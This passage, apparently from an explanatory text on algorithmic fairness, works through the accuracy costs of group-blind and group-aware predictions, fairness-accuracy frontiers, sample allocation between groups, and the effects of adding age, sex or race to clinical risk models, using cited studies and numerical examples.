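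The last row follows from the same formula with R² = 1, because a model that takes the group as an input can predict it exactly. Such a model closes the gap by shifting each group's predictions by a constant. A group-blind model can't do this, and any weight it puts on the predictive combination of features produces a proportional gap, so it has to give up nearly all of that combination. In the aligned regime with R² = 0.11, closing the gap increases the error by 1.10, almost the entire variance of the best prediction, 1.12. When the groups hardly differ, the average gap is only 0.2, but closing it still increases the error by 1.01.

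The real data looked much like the aligned regime. The researchers predicted students' running scores one step ahead in three data sets. They compared the accuracy lost by closing the average gap with the variance of the predictions, which is the accuracy a model would lose by predicting the same score for everybody.

| Data and groups | Variation in group membership that the student's record explains (R²) | Cost as a share of the predictions' variance |
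|---|---|---|
| ASSISTments: students of higher- and lower-scoring schools | 3.0% | 85% |
| Eedi: eligible for financial support or not | 1.7% | 95% |
| Open University: deprived home area or not | 1.6% | 79% |
| Open University: disabled or not | 0.4% | 60% |
| Open University: women and men | 6.0% | 7% |

Removing the group difference reduced accuracy more than might be expected, given that a student's record explained at most 6% of the variation in group membership. The groups differed mainly in how much they knew, and knowledge also predicts the next score. Gender was an exception that supports this explanation. It was the easiest group to infer from the records, but closing its gap reduced accuracy by far the least, because the parts of the record that distinguish women from men had little to do with knowledge. The gaps by gender and by disability were similar in size (2.4 and 2.9 points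 on a 0–100 scale), yet closing the disability gap reduced accuracy eight times as much.

Running scores change slowly and are easy to predict, so the percentages in the table are unusually high. Predicting single answers on Eedi is harder, and closing the gap there raised the Brier score by 0.02. It also lowered the network's chance of ranking a correct answer above a wrong one from 0.72 to 0.64 (guessing would give 0.5).

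The method of removal also affects how much of the gap remains. Erasing the group signal from the network's internal summary of a pupil left 61% of the gap in its predictions. The network also used the topic of the next question, and the two groups of pupils tended to get different topics. Correcting the final prediction removed nearly all of the gap.

A designer can estimate the accuracy loss before applying such a correction. Hounzinhin and colleagues fit the predictor and a model of group membership on some of the data, estimate the loss on a second part and check it on a third. On Eedi the estimated losses were between 0.018 and 0.023 and the measured losses between 0.017 and 0.027. On ASSISTments, where the test schools were new, nothing the group model had learned carried over, and the procedure gave no estimate. Applying the correction anyway raised the Brier score by 0.26 in one of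 the five splits, enough to ruin the predictions. The estimate can also be too high if the group model is too simple. In one simulated case it was 1 when the smallest possible loss was 0.5.

### Guessing the group

A group-blind model can close the average gap with the least loss of accuracy by subtracting from each person's prediction a multiple of their estimated probability of belonging to one of the groups. Suppose, for example, that there are equal numbers of men and women, and that scores depend only on practice, averaging 80 for people who practised and 60 for people who did not. Three quarters of the men practised but only a quarter of the women. The model's inputs also include first names, and nine tenths of each sex have a name typical of that sex. Names do not affect scores, so the accurate prediction ignores them and averages 75 for men and 65 for women.

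| | Chance of being a woman | Accurate prediction | Prediction with equal averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised, female-typical name | 75% | 80 | 83.7 |
| Practised, male-typical name | 4% | 80 | 73.2 |
| Did not practise, female-typical name | 96% | 60 | 66.8 |
| Did not practise, male-typical name | 25% | 60 | 56.3 |

The average prediction is now 70 for both sexes. But predictions for two people who practised equally can differ by 10.5 points because of their names, which have nothing to do with the score. The correction was supposed to raise women's predictions, yet it lowers them for women with male-typical names. The extra error is 36.8. A group-aware model could equalize the averages with an extra error of 25 by adding 5 points for every woman and subtracting 5 for every man, whatever their names.

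A stricter requirement, *demographic parity*, asks for the whole distribution of predictions to be the same in both groups. Chzhen and Schreuder (2020), in *An example of prediction which complies with Demographic Parity*, construct group-blind regressions that meet it. Their rule compares how common a person's features are in each group. If the features are more common in group 1, the rule ranks the person's ordinary prediction among the predictions for all such people and assigns the value at the same rank in a target distribution. It does the same for people whose features are more common in group 2, and keeps the ordinary prediction for people whose features are equally common in both.

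One version of the rule also makes the average squared change from the best group-blind prediction equal in the two groups. This version meets several formal standards of fairness, but its inventors advise against using it because a member of a disadvantaged group who resembles the majority receives the majority's correction and may end up worse off. They suggest letting the model use group membership, which removes the need to guess it. They add that if the other features completely identify the group, a model can do everything without group membership that it could do with it.

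Their note left open whether some other group-blind rule could satisfy demographic parity with less error and without guessing a person's group. Divol and Gaucher (2024), in *Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework*, answer much of this for two groups. The most accurate group-blind rule that satisfies demographic parity depends on a person's features only through the ordinary group-blind prediction and an estimate of group membership, so guessing is part of the best solution. They describe this as an indirect form of disparate treatment, the legal term for treating people differently because of their group.

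They also prove that the best group-blind rule can reorder people within a group, placing someone with a higher ordinary prediction below someone with a lower one. The best group-aware rule keeps the original order. For yes-or-no decisions, Divol and Gaucher show how to construct cases in which the best group-blind rule with equal acceptance rates rejects a candidate under a lenient standard but accepts the same candidate under a stricter one.

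Requiring only partial parity also means choosing whose predictions to correct. Generali Lince, Flamary and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression*, study penalties that reduce the difference between the groups' distributions without eliminating it, both for models that use group membership and for models that don't. One penalty, based on the squared distance between the distributions, moves the whole population part of the way to parity. Another, based on how much the distributions overlap, achieves parity for some individuals and leaves the rest unchanged.

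Some designers have to guess people's groups because nobody recorded them. Lin and Booth (2026), in *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, fit a model that sorts people into hidden classes using features likely to differ between groups. They then remove from every feature the part that the estimated class probabilities predict, and build the final model from what remains. On three standard data sets, including one of COMPAS scores, they report much smaller group disparities with a modest loss of accuracy.

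How well the approach works depends on how closely the hidden classes match the real groups. For yes-or-no outcomes, Lin and Booth suggest choosing among candidate features partly by how similar the outcomes of the resulting classes are. Classes unrelated to the real groups would also have similar outcomes, so this test could lead a designer to choose classes that match the groups poorly. A designer who cannot record the group for everyone could record it for a small sample and check the classes against it.

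## One shared model for two groups, and equal errors as the aim

A group-blind model treats two people with the same features alike, but it can be far more accurate for one group than for the other. When women are a tenth of the graduates and the true gap is 4 points, the squared bias is 12.96 for women and 0.16 for men. The variance is the same for both, so the error gap is 12.8 however many cases the designer has. The group-aware prediction has an error gap of 8.9 at 100 cases, but it closes as the data grow.

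How much this matters depends on what people want from the prediction. A job applicant may care most about being treated the same as an equally qualified rival, while a patient may care more about a correct diagnosis. Liang, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, begin with a hospital whose software is right for 90% of one group's patients and 50% of the other's. That hospital has a problem even if its software never uses group membership, because on this view fairness means a small gap in error between the groups.

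### The fairness-accuracy frontier

Liang and colleagues describe each possible rule by a pair of numbers, its error for each group. One pair beats another if neither group's error is higher, the gap between the errors is no wider, and at least one of these three quantities is smaller. The *fairness-accuracy frontier* is the set of attainable pairs that no other attainable pair beats. It includes the preferred pair of designers with different priorities, whether they want the lowest average error, the lowest error for the worse-off group or the smallest gap.

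The frontier's shape depends on the inputs. A group's best rule is the one that gives that group its lowest possible error. Inputs are *group-balanced* if each group's best rule has a lower error on that group than on the other, regardless of the groups' relative sizes. Inputs are *group-skewed* if one group has the lower error even under the other group's best rule.

Suppose that all graduates have the same observed features, so a group-blind rule predicts one number for everyone, and that data are unlimited. Women average 78 and men 74. The noise variance is 100 for women, and the table compares two possible values for men. Each cell gives the women's risk, then the men's.

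| Rule | Men's noise variance 110 (group-balanced) | Men's noise variance 140 (group-skewed) |
|---|---|---|
| Blind, best for women (predict 78) | 100 and 126 | 100 and 156 |
| Blind, best for men (predict 74) | 116 and 110 | 116 and 140 |
| Blind, equal errors (predict 74.75 or 71) | 110.6 and 110.6 | 149 and 149 |
| Aware, most accurate | 100 and 110 | 100 and 140 |
| Aware, equal errors | 110 and 110 | 140 and 140 |

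In the group-balanced case, the blind frontier consists of the predictions from 74 to 78. Moving along it lowers the error for one sex and raises it for the other, and the two errors are equal at a point between 74 and 78.

In the group-skewed case, women have the lower error even when the designer makes the best possible prediction for men. The gap is then 24, and a group-blind designer can narrow it further only by making predictions worse for both sexes. Predicting 71, which is below the average for either sex, raises both errors to 149. That pair is on the frontier because some designers would choose it. Liang and colleagues point to an experiment in which 31% of participants chose a more equal division of money that left everyone worse off. *Algorithm Design* (2026), the final version of their paper, concludes that fairness can justify lowering accuracy for both groups if and only if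 the inputs are group-skewed.

For linear models, Fallah and colleagues show that the inputs are group-balanced if the groups' noise variances differ by no more than the extra error each group would have under the other's best model. That extra error is 4² = 16 here, so a difference of 10 passes the test and a difference of 40 fails it. Inputs always pass when the groups have equal noise. Skew is likely when the inputs describe one group better than the other. Liang and colleagues collect examples of this, including health-care costs, which track the medical needs of white patients more closely than those of Black patients, and SAT scores, which are more informative to colleges about high-income students than low-income ones.

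### What access to the group adds

A designer who may use sex can give each group its own best rule, which produces the fourth row of the table. The only remaining decision is whether to narrow the gap by deliberately worsening the better-off group's predictions. In the group-skewed case, this would mean predicting about 84 for every woman, although the designer knows that women average 78. Men, the worse-off group, have a risk of 140 at every point on the aware frontier and between 140 and 156 on the blind frontier. Being able to use sex therefore never raises the worse-off group's error and usually lowers it.

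Liang and colleagues also prove that excluding group identity is strictly worse for every designer they consider if and only if the other inputs are strictly group-balanced, meaning that each group's best rule gives that group a lower error than the other group. The group-balanced case in the table shows why. For any pair of risks on the blind frontier, if the women's risk is at most 110, an aware rule can match it and give men 110, the lowest risk that men can have. If the women's risk is above 110, an aware rule can give both groups 110. The aware pair is better in both cases.

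In the group-skewed case the argument fails at one point, where the designer predicts 74 for everybody. Men then have their lowest possible risk, 140, and women have a lower risk, 116. A group-aware rule could reduce women's risk further, but that would widen the gap. So a designer who prefers this pair of risks to any other loses nothing if the law bans using sex in predictions.

The general proof relies on the fact that leaving group membership out of a model's inputs never changes the lowest error it can reach for a single group. For example, a rule that aims only to minimize error for men can treat everybody as a man. Access to group membership lets the designer reach the lowest error for both groups at once.

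The designer in Liang and colleagues' theorem is more like a regulator, who controls the inputs while somebody else, such as a bank or a hospital, builds the most accurate algorithm it can from them. The regulator can ban an input, coarsen it or add noise to it, and can treat each group's inputs differently. In 1997, for example, administrators at the University of California, Berkeley gave the law school's admissions committee applicants' test scores in broad bands instead of exact numbers. The theorem compares the best way of coarsening the inputs with group membership included and the best way without it, so it should not be read as advice to hand group membership to whoever builds the model. A regulator who can only pass on group membership unaltered or ban it may do better with the ban.

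In an example from Liang and colleagues, half of the people in each of two groups, Red and Blue, need a yes and half need a no. A test is always right for Red and right 60% of the time for Blue. An agent who wants accuracy and sees the test will make no errors for Red and will be wrong 40% of the time for Blue. A regulator who cares only about the gap in error rates, and can't use group membership, will ban the test, which leaves the agent guessing and wrong half the time for both groups. If the regulator can use group membership, it can garble the Red results until they too are right only 60% of the time. Both groups then have an error rate of 40%, lower than under the ban, and the gap is still zero. Liang and colleagues prove more generally that, once group identity is allowed, a complete ban on any other input that would change decisions in both groups is worse for every designer.

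These results hold only if the agent prefers each group's best rule to having no information. Otherwise, the regulator cannot induce the agent to use that rule. The proof also covers only yes-or-no decisions, so the table of test scores illustrates the geometry but is not a case of the theorem.

A more basic objection is that "every designer" includes only designers who judge a rule by the two groups' errors. Garbling the test for Red patients treats them worse because of their group, and a judge who reasons as the court did in *Manhart* would reject it whatever the resulting errors. The framework gives no weight to the decision disparity, so the theorem can't settle an argument between someone who wants equal errors and someone who wants equal treatment.

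### The cost of estimating a shared model

To draw the frontier, a designer has to know how features and outcomes are distributed in each group, but in practice has only a sample. Liu and Molinari (2024), in *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, show how to estimate the frontier and how to test, in large samples, whether a given algorithm lies on it. This test is useful in American employment law. An employer can defend a selection process that disadvantages one group by showing a business need for it, and a challenger can reply that another process would meet the need with less harm. If the employer's algorithm is off the frontier, such a process exists.

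Fallah and colleagues ask how much a limited sample costs when one linear model must serve two groups whose outcomes depend on the features in different ways. The designer minimises

q × (women's risk) + (1 − q) × (men's risk),

where q is the weight on women. If women are a tenth of the population, a designer who counts every person equally sets q to 0.1, and one who counts the two groups equally sets it to 0.5. With group-balanced inputs, changing q from 0 to 1 traces out the whole frontier. But q is not itself a measure of fairness, because raising it beyond the point of equal errors opens a gap in the other direction.

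Suppose that scores depend on hours of practice, measured from an average that both sexes share. An extra hour adds 3 points to a woman's score and 1 point to a man's. Women's hours vary more, with a variance of 4 against 1 for men. If q = 0.5, the best shared slope is

(4 × 3 + 1 × 1)/(4 + 1) = 2.6.

The halfway slope of 2 would be worse, because the same error in the slope adds more prediction error in the group whose hours vary more. With a slope of 2.6, the women's extra error is 4 × 0.4² = 0.64 and the men's is 1 × 1.6² = 2.56. The average, 1.6, is the extra error from sharing one model, and more data would not reduce it.

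Estimating the shared model from a finite sample adds a further loss, which Fallah and colleagues call the *welfare loss from estimation*. It is the amount by which the fitted model's weighted error exceeds that of the best shared model. If the sample gives a slope of 2.7, the women's extra error falls by 0.28, from 0.64 to 0.36, and the men's rises by 0.33, from 2.56 to 2.89, but the welfare loss is only 0.025.

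The loss is so small because the weighted error is lowest at a slope of 2.6, and a small step away from a minimum changes the error very little. But 2.6 is not the minimum for either group. Moving the slope towards 3 helps the women and hurts the men, and moving it towards 1 does the reverse, so the two effects almost cancel in the weighted total.

The welfare loss falls in proportion to 1/n and this transfer between the groups in proportion to 1/√n, so a hundred times as much data makes the loss a hundred times smaller but the typical transfer only ten times smaller. For large samples and a simple pattern of features, Fallah and colleagues prove that almost half the time a given group ends up better off than it would under the best shared model. The two groups can never both gain from the same sample, because the weighted error can't fall below its minimum.

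Averaged over many samples, error in the slope increases the loss for both groups, but by four times as much for the women as for the men, because the variance of the women's hours is four times as large. Collecting equal numbers of women and men does not change this ratio. If hours varied equally in both groups, the expected losses would be equal even if the data contained far more men than women.

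### How to divide the data between the groups

The size of the welfare loss depends on what the designer already knows. A lender may know the characteristics of everybody who applied for a loan but the repayment record of only a few. In the example, such a designer would know the variances of 4 and 1 and would have to estimate only the two slopes. Fallah and colleagues prove that no method then has a smaller worst-case loss than fitting a separate slope for each sex and combining the two in the known proportions. This loss is a variance term, which depends on the noise, the sample sizes and the spread of the features, but not on how far apart the two slopes are. With a noise variance of 100 and 50 cases of each sex, it is about 1.0 in the example.

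A designer who doesn't know the variances has to estimate them too, in effect by fitting one weighted regression to everybody. This adds what Fallah and colleagues call a bias term. Even if the designer knew that the slopes were exactly 3 and 1, a sample variance of 3.5 for women's hours instead of the true 4 would make the blended slope 2.56 instead of 2.6. The term grows with the square of the difference between the slopes, and it is zero when q is 0 or 1 because no blending is needed. Unlike the bias of a group-blind average, it shrinks as the data grow.

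The two terms call for different samples. To reduce the variance term, the designer should collect women and men in the ratio

qσ₁ρ₁ : (1 − q)σ₂ρ₂,

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each group and ρ that of the feature. More cases should come from a group if the designer gives it more weight, its outcomes are noisier or its features vary more. Survey statisticians divide samples between parts of a population by a similar rule, known as Neyman allocation. In the practice example the rule gives two women for every man. With 100 cases it lowers the loss from about 1.0 to 0.9, which is a modest gain for the trouble of recruiting unevenly.

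To reduce the bias term, the designer should collect equal numbers from both groups whatever the weight q, as long as neither group has more extreme feature values relative to its spread. The best split therefore moves towards equal numbers as the groups become more different. In the practice example, if hours are normally distributed, the bias term is only about 0.02, so the variance rule determines the split. The bias term would be as large as the variance term only if the slopes differed by about 14 points per hour. Sharing a model would then add about 78 to the error, and no way of dividing the sample would help much. The bias term is a larger part of the total when a model has many features and few cases.

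Fallah and colleagues tested the theory on simulated data with 15 features. When each group had 30 cases and the features varied two and a half times as much in the blue group as in the red one, estimation raised the blue group's error more. When the features varied equally, both groups' errors rose by about the same amount, even though one group had 50 cases and the other 30. When the designer knew how the features varied, the best share of red cases was about 0.71, against 0.73 in theory. When the designer did not know this, the best share moved from near the red group's weight towards one half as the groups' coefficients differed more.

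They also looked for the point on the true frontier that was closest to each fitted model. When a designer put a very high or very low weight on the red group, the fitted model matched a less extreme weight. A small sample thus pulls the result towards a compromise that the designer did not choose. The simulated data met the assumptions of the theory, so these experiments check the mathematics but can't show how large the effects are in lending or medicine.

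A designer can compare several fitted models before choosing the weight q, and the guarantee still holds, because Fallah and colleagues bound the models' errors for all weights at once. The bound depends on the sample size of each group, so a small sample from either group weakens the guarantee.

### Blindness and equal error rates in yes-or-no decisions

When the decision is a yes or a no, designers often compare error rates instead of squared errors. *Equality of opportunity* requires that people who merit a yes, such as applicants who would repay a loan, get one equally often in both groups. Hou and Zhang (2024), in *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification*, allow the two rates to differ by at most α and ask how much this limit reduces accuracy. The limit must hold with high probability for any data distribution and a finite sample. The training data record each person's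 group, but only the group-aware classifier may use it when making decisions. American colleges are in the group-blind position because the Supreme Court has ruled out the use of race in admissions.

Without a fairness rule, the most accurate classifier gives a yes to anyone whose probability of a good outcome is above one half. Hou and Zhang show that the most accurate fair classifier moves this cutoff by a multiplier k times an adjustment that depends on the person. The group-aware classifier uses the person's group to determine the direction of the adjustment. The group-blind classifier has to use the person's probability of belonging to each group, and the adjustment is weak where group membership is uncertain.

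Suppose that qualified women get a yes 5 percentage points less often than qualified men. A group-aware designer can close the gap by raising the women's rate by 5 points. A group-blind designer who knows first names can raise the rate for people with female-typical names, but this also benefits some men. If 90% of each sex have a name typical of that sex, the rate for female-typical names has to rise by 6.25 points to close the gap. If only 55% do, it has to rise by 50 points, and many of the additional yeses will be mistakes.

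Hou and Zhang prove that the multiplier k stays below a constant for the group-aware classifier, even as α approaches zero. For the group-blind classifier, some distributions make it as large as a constant times 1/α. This matters because k magnifies every error of estimation. Compared with the best classifier that satisfies the same fairness rule, the fitted classifier's additional share of wrong decisions is at most of the order

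kε + a^(1+γ) + (kb)^(1+γ).

Here ε is the uncertainty in measuring the gap from the sample, a is the error in the estimated outcome probabilities, and b is the error in the estimated adjustments. The uncertainty ε falls in proportion to 1/√n. For a group-blind classifier, b includes errors in guessing the group. The exponent γ is larger when fewer people are close to the cutoff. In the group-blind worst case, the first term is about ε/α, so halving the permitted gap α doubles it.

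A matching lower bound shows that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors, so this is the *minimax* penalty for blindness. If α is smaller than roughly ε plus the error from guessing groups, any method that meets the guarantee will lose a fixed amount of accuracy for some distributions. In the extreme case, a classifier can give everyone the same answer, which guarantees that there is no gap. A group-aware classifier also fails when α is below the order of ε, but it avoids the error from guessing groups.

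These are worst cases, and a group-blind classifier will lose much less if its inputs reveal the group well. The constants in the guarantee are also very loose. Taken literally, they would require more than 200 million qualified people in each group to guarantee a gap below 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. Hou and Zhang say that they did not look for the tightest constant, so the useful part of the result is how the loss grows with 1/α. A designer who must stay group-blind can avoid much of that loss by accepting a gap of a few points instead of almost none.

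## Clinical models that add group attributes: which groups gain and which lose

The result that access to group membership never harms the worse-off group assumes that the designer knows each group's best rule. In practice, a hospital fits a model of a fixed form to a few thousand patients and usually picks the one with the lowest average error. Adding sex, age or race to such a model can make its predictions worse for some groups.

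Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, tested how often adding group attributes to clinical models makes predictions worse for some groups. Their *fair use* condition requires that each group's error be no higher than under a model trained without the group attributes, and no higher than it would be if the group's members claimed to belong to another group. When this holds, patients who want an accurate prediction have no reason to hide or misreport their sex or HIV status. The condition applies to group averages, so an individual may still get a worse prediction, and it does not limit decision disparity.

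The researchers used seven sets of patient records. Their models predicted sleep apnea, heart disease, or death among patients in intensive care, in shock from heart failure or on kidney support. The groups were combinations of two attributes, usually age and sex. The models were logistic regressions, random forests (which combine many decision trees) and small neural networks. Each type of model received the attributes in three ways:

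- *One-hot encoding* adds one term for sex and another for age.
- *Intersectional encoding* adds a term for every combination, such as women over 60.
- *Decoupling* trains a separate model for every combination, using only that group's patients.

The researchers trained each model on 80% of the records and tested it on the rest.

### One data set, group by group

The kidney records cover about 2,000 critically ill patients, roughly half of whom died. The researchers fitted a logistic regression with 78 inputs to predict death, then added one-hot encodings of sex and race. The table gives error rates on test patients, with gains in percentage points relative to the group-blind model.

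| Group | Group-blind error | Error with sex and race | Gain from adding them | Gain from a separate model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 59.0 | 55.5 | +3.5 | +33.1 |
| White women | 23.9 | 21.9 | +2.0 | +2.0 |
| Other women | 27.0 | 20.4 | +6.6 | +9.1 |
| Black men | 26.7 | 29.4 | −2.7 | +15.6 |
| White men | 30.0 | 21.9 | +8.1 | +3.7 |
| Other men | 23.4 | 25.3 | −1.9 | +1.3 |
| Everyone | 28.5 | 27.1 | +1.4 | |

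Adding sex and race to the model lowered its overall error but worsened predictions for black men and for men in the "other" race category. For the "other" men, error would have been 5.6 points lower if they had reported a different race, so the model fails both parts of fair use.

Suriyakumar and colleagues report the two losses as statistically significant, but the test data contain only about 400 patients, or fewer than 70 per group on average. In a group of that size, a loss of 2 or 3 points corresponds to one or two patients.

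The simplest remedy is to give the harmed groups the group-blind prediction. The researchers also suggest giving each group whichever of the three models predicts best for it. A designer should choose the model using different patients from those used to report the gain, because when the best of three models is picked on 70 patients, part of its lead is due to chance.

As with the kidney model, logistic regression with one-hot encoding, the standard choice for clinical models, significantly harmed at least one group in at least four of the other six data sets.

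### Why a group can lose

One reason a group can lose is that the model's form is too simple. In an invented example from the same paper, 25 young men and 25 old women are ill, while 24 young women and 27 old men are healthy. A model without group attributes predicts that everyone is healthy and makes 50 mistakes. One-hot encoding gives the model one term for age and one for sex, and no sum of two such terms can separate the ill groups from the healthy ones. The best such a model can do is predict that everyone is ill except the old men. It makes only 24 mistakes, but they are all on young women, whom the first model classified correctly. A model with a term for each of the four combinations would make no mistakes.

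The sleep apnea results were similar. Adding age and sex lowered the overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%. The error fell from 38.1% to 26.8% for women under 30, but rose from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30. Because the model was fitted to these same patients, the increases must come from its form or its training objective, and more patients would not necessarily remove them.

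Too few cases can also turn an apparent gain into a loss. Suppose that 52% of a group are ill and no other input helps, so the best prediction for everyone in the group is "ill". In about a third of samples of 125 people from this group, the healthy outnumber the ill, and a group-aware model trained on such a sample predicts "healthy" for the whole group. In a similar example from the paper, the model appears to lower the group's error by 4 points in training but raises it by 4 points in use. A change in the group's illness rate after training can have the same effect.

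The training objective can also be the problem. A hospital may care about the percentage of wrong predictions, but most methods minimise a substitute that is easier to optimise. A support vector machine, for example, penalises a misclassified patient in proportion to the patient's distance from the dividing line. One extreme patient can then pull a group's line so far that the model misclassifies several ordinary patients. A model that minimised the number of mistakes would misclassify only the extreme patient.

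Finally, designers often choose between candidate models by their overall error. In another invented example, groups A and B each start with 20 mistakes, and a model can use only one of two diagnostic tests. The first test cuts group B's mistakes to 5 and leaves group A's at 20. The second cuts group A's to 10 and leaves group B's at 20. A designer who looks only at the total picks the first test, which gives 25 mistakes instead of 30, and group A gains nothing from reporting its membership.

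### Shared or separate models

Separate models avoid most of these problems if there is enough data. *To Split or Not to Split* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) compares the best single group-blind classifier with the best pair of separate classifiers, judging each option by the error of the worse-off group. With unlimited data, separate classifiers are never worse, and two factors determine how much better they are.

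The gain from separate models depends on how far outcomes differ between groups among people with the same features, and on how much the groups' features overlap. If the difference in outcomes is a constant Δ and the groups have the same mix of features, separate models lower the squared error by Δ²/4, which is the squared bias of the group-blind average in the maths-test example. If the groups' features do not overlap at all, a single rule can already treat each group differently, so splitting does not reduce the error. In the first-names example the features partly overlap, and the formula of Wang and colleagues gives the same gain as before.

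With limited data, training a separate model for each group can make predictions worse for the smaller group, because its model may fit noise. The clinical tests show both gains and losses. The table gives each gain as the fall in test error, in percentage points, compared with a group-blind model of the same type.

| Data set | Records | One-hot logistic regression: overall | Separate logistic regressions: overall | Worst group | Separate random forests: overall | Worst group |
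|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 181 | −1.3 | +2.6 | −8.4 | −1.3 | −18.6 |
| Sleep apnea | 1,152 | −1.0 | +7.0 | −7.8 | +5.3 | −6.0 |
| Shock (many hospitals) | 1,341 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −8.6 | +3.9 | +0.4 |
| Shock (one hospital) | 5,289 | +0.3 | +2.2 | 0.0 | +2.9 | +1.1 |
| Intensive care, by age and HIV status | 7,797 | 0.0 | +0.4 | −23.3 | +0.6 | 0.0 |
| Intensive care, by age and sex | 25,366 | −0.2 | +3.2 | −0.6 | +2.4 | +0.2 |

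Adding the attributes in the standard way reduced overall test error in only one of the six data sets and increased it in four, as one would expect where the true gaps are below break-even. Separate models usually reduced overall error, and separate random forests harmed a group only in the two smallest data sets. The size of the smallest group matters more than the total sample size. In the data set of 7,797 intensive-care patients, which was divided partly by HIV status, separate logistic regressions raised one group's error by 23.3 points.

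The neural network results are weaker evidence. Some networks were wrong for about half the patients or more, so a gain over an equally poor group-blind network means little.

### Splitting an error gap into its parts

The choice between a shared and a separate model also depends on why one group has the higher error. For squared errors, the decomposition in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* can be written as

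error gap = (σ₁² − σ₀²) + (bias₁² − bias₀²) + (variance₁ − variance₀).

Suppose 10 of 100 graduates are women, the gap is the usual 4 points, and the noise variance is 110 for women and 100 for men.

| Prediction | Noise | Bias | Variance | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group-blind | 10 | 12.8 | 0 | 22.8 |
| Group-aware | 10 | 0 | 9.9 | 19.9 |

The two gaps are similar in size, but adding sex to the model removes the bias in the first, while collecting more women's scores reduces the variance in the second. Neither step changes the noise, which only a more informative input can reduce.

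The same reasoning helps with the kidney data, although error rates do not split into bias, variance and noise as neatly as squared errors do. The group-blind model was wrong for 59% of black women and 24% of white women. A separate model for black women cut their error to about 26%. It was trained on fewer patients, which raises variance, and used the same inputs, which leaves noise unchanged, so most of the gap must have been bias from applying everyone's coefficients to black women. The test set was small, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a fall of 33 points is hard to attribute to chance alone.

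### How hard it is to detect a loss

Losses of one or two points are much harder to establish. Monteiro Paes, Long and colleagues (2022), in *On the Epistemic Limits of Personalized Prediction*, study this with a measure they call the *benefit of personalization*, the smallest gain that any group receives:

γ = minimum over groups of (group-blind error − group-aware error).

If γ is positive, every group gains. In the kidney data, γ was −2.7 points. The researchers also fitted a logistic regression to census records and added sex, race and immigration status. On 24,720 held-out people, overall error fell by 0.2 points because it fell by 0.4 points in the largest group, which had 60% of the people. But error rose in six of the eight groups, and γ was −2.8 points.

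Suppose an auditor wants to know whether every group gains at least ε or some group loses. The auditor can make two mistakes, approving a harmful model or rejecting a good one. A coin toss has an average error rate of 50% across the two. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a *minimax* bound, which takes the best possible test and asks how badly it does on the least favourable data. Their proof compares a situation in which no group loses with one in which a single group, picked at random, does. If there are many small groups, some of them will seem to lose by chance in both situations. With d groups of m people each,

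sum of the two error rates ≥ 1 − (1 + 4ε²)^(m/2) / √d.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues state the result for the average of the two rates, but their proof bounds the sum, so the lower bound on the average is half what they state. Each extra yes-or-no attribute doubles the number of groups, d, and halves the number of records per group, m. If an auditor had a record for each of 8 billion people and wanted to confirm a gain of one percentage point, the average error would be at least about 6% with 18 attributes and at least about 49% with 19, which create 524,288 groups of about 15,000 people. Monteiro Paes and colleagues put the limit at three attributes for 50,000 records.

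More recent work finds that the limit is stricter. Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues (2025), in *When Machine Learning Gets Personal*, tighten the bound and extend it to numerical predictions. One reason for the difference is that the worst case in the older proof has a two-point loss when ε is one point, and a larger loss is easier to detect. For yes-or-no predictions, the newer bound requires each group to have at least

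m = ln(1 + 4d(1 − 2v)²) / ln(1 + ε²)

people before the floor on the average error can fall to v. With three attributes (d = 8), a one-point gain and v = 25%, this gives ln 9 / ln 1.0001, or about 22,000 people per group and 176,000 in all. The table applies the newer bound to a one-point gain.

| Yes-or-no attributes | Groups | People per group in 50,000 records | Floor on average error | Records needed for a 25% floor |
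|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 25,000 | none | 22,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 12,500 | 30% | 64,000 |
| 3 | 8 | 6,250 | 42% | 176,000 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,562 | 48% | 1.1 million |
| 10 | 1,024 | 49 | 50% | 71 million |

These figures assume groups of equal size. When sizes differ, the smallest groups are the hardest to check, and they often have the most to gain or lose.

The table also assumes an extreme worst case, in which exactly one of the two models is right for every person. In practice, adding sex to a clinical model changes the prediction for a minority of patients. If only a tenth of people get a right answer from one model and a wrong answer from the other, the same bound requires about a tenth as many records, or about 17,600 for three attributes. An auditor can count these disagreements before deciding whether a test is worthwhile. In the kidney data, with about 70 test patients in each of six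 groups, the floor is still 47% for a one-point gain even under this assumption. A large loss in a group the auditor named in advance is easier to detect, because the auditor does not have to search for it.

Cornelis and colleagues applied their method to intensive care patients at one large hospital. They trained neural networks with and without age and race to predict whether a stay would exceed three days and, separately, how long it would last.

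| Group | Patients | Gain in accuracy, stay over three days (points) | Fall in squared error, length of stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, over 45 | 8,443 | +0.63 | 0.0021 |
| White, 18–45 | 1,146 | +0.44 | 0.0023 |
| Nonwhite, over 45 | 3,052 | −0.26 | 0.0108 |
| Nonwhite, 18–45 | 696 | −2.16 | 0.0212 |
| Everyone | 13,337 | +0.26 | 0.0051 |

Adding group attributes again improves the yes-or-no prediction overall but worsens it for two groups. The largest loss amounts to about 15 of the 696 younger nonwhite patients. For a minimum gain of 0.2 points, any test on these data would have an average error above 40%, so none can reliably confirm that every group gains. The researchers conclude that a hospital would probably keep the group-blind classifier.

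When the same researchers predicted length of stay, all four groups gained, and the younger nonwhite patients gained the most. The floor was below 5% if the individual gains follow the Laplace distribution, which fitted them best. The researchers accept the gains as real because the smallest, 0.0021, exceeds their threshold of 0.002. This is weak support, because a low floor means only that the bound does not rule out a reliable test, and their comparison ignores the sampling error in the smallest gain, which barely passes the threshold.

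## Race in risk scores for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer

The clinical studies described so far compared models' errors and found that adding age, sex or race can raise the error for some groups. But doctors mostly use a risk score to decide whether to offer a drug or a scan, and a more accurate score helps a patient only if it changes that decision. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many decisions change when a score includes race, and how much those changes are worth.

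They took three clinically recommended tools that use race as an input.

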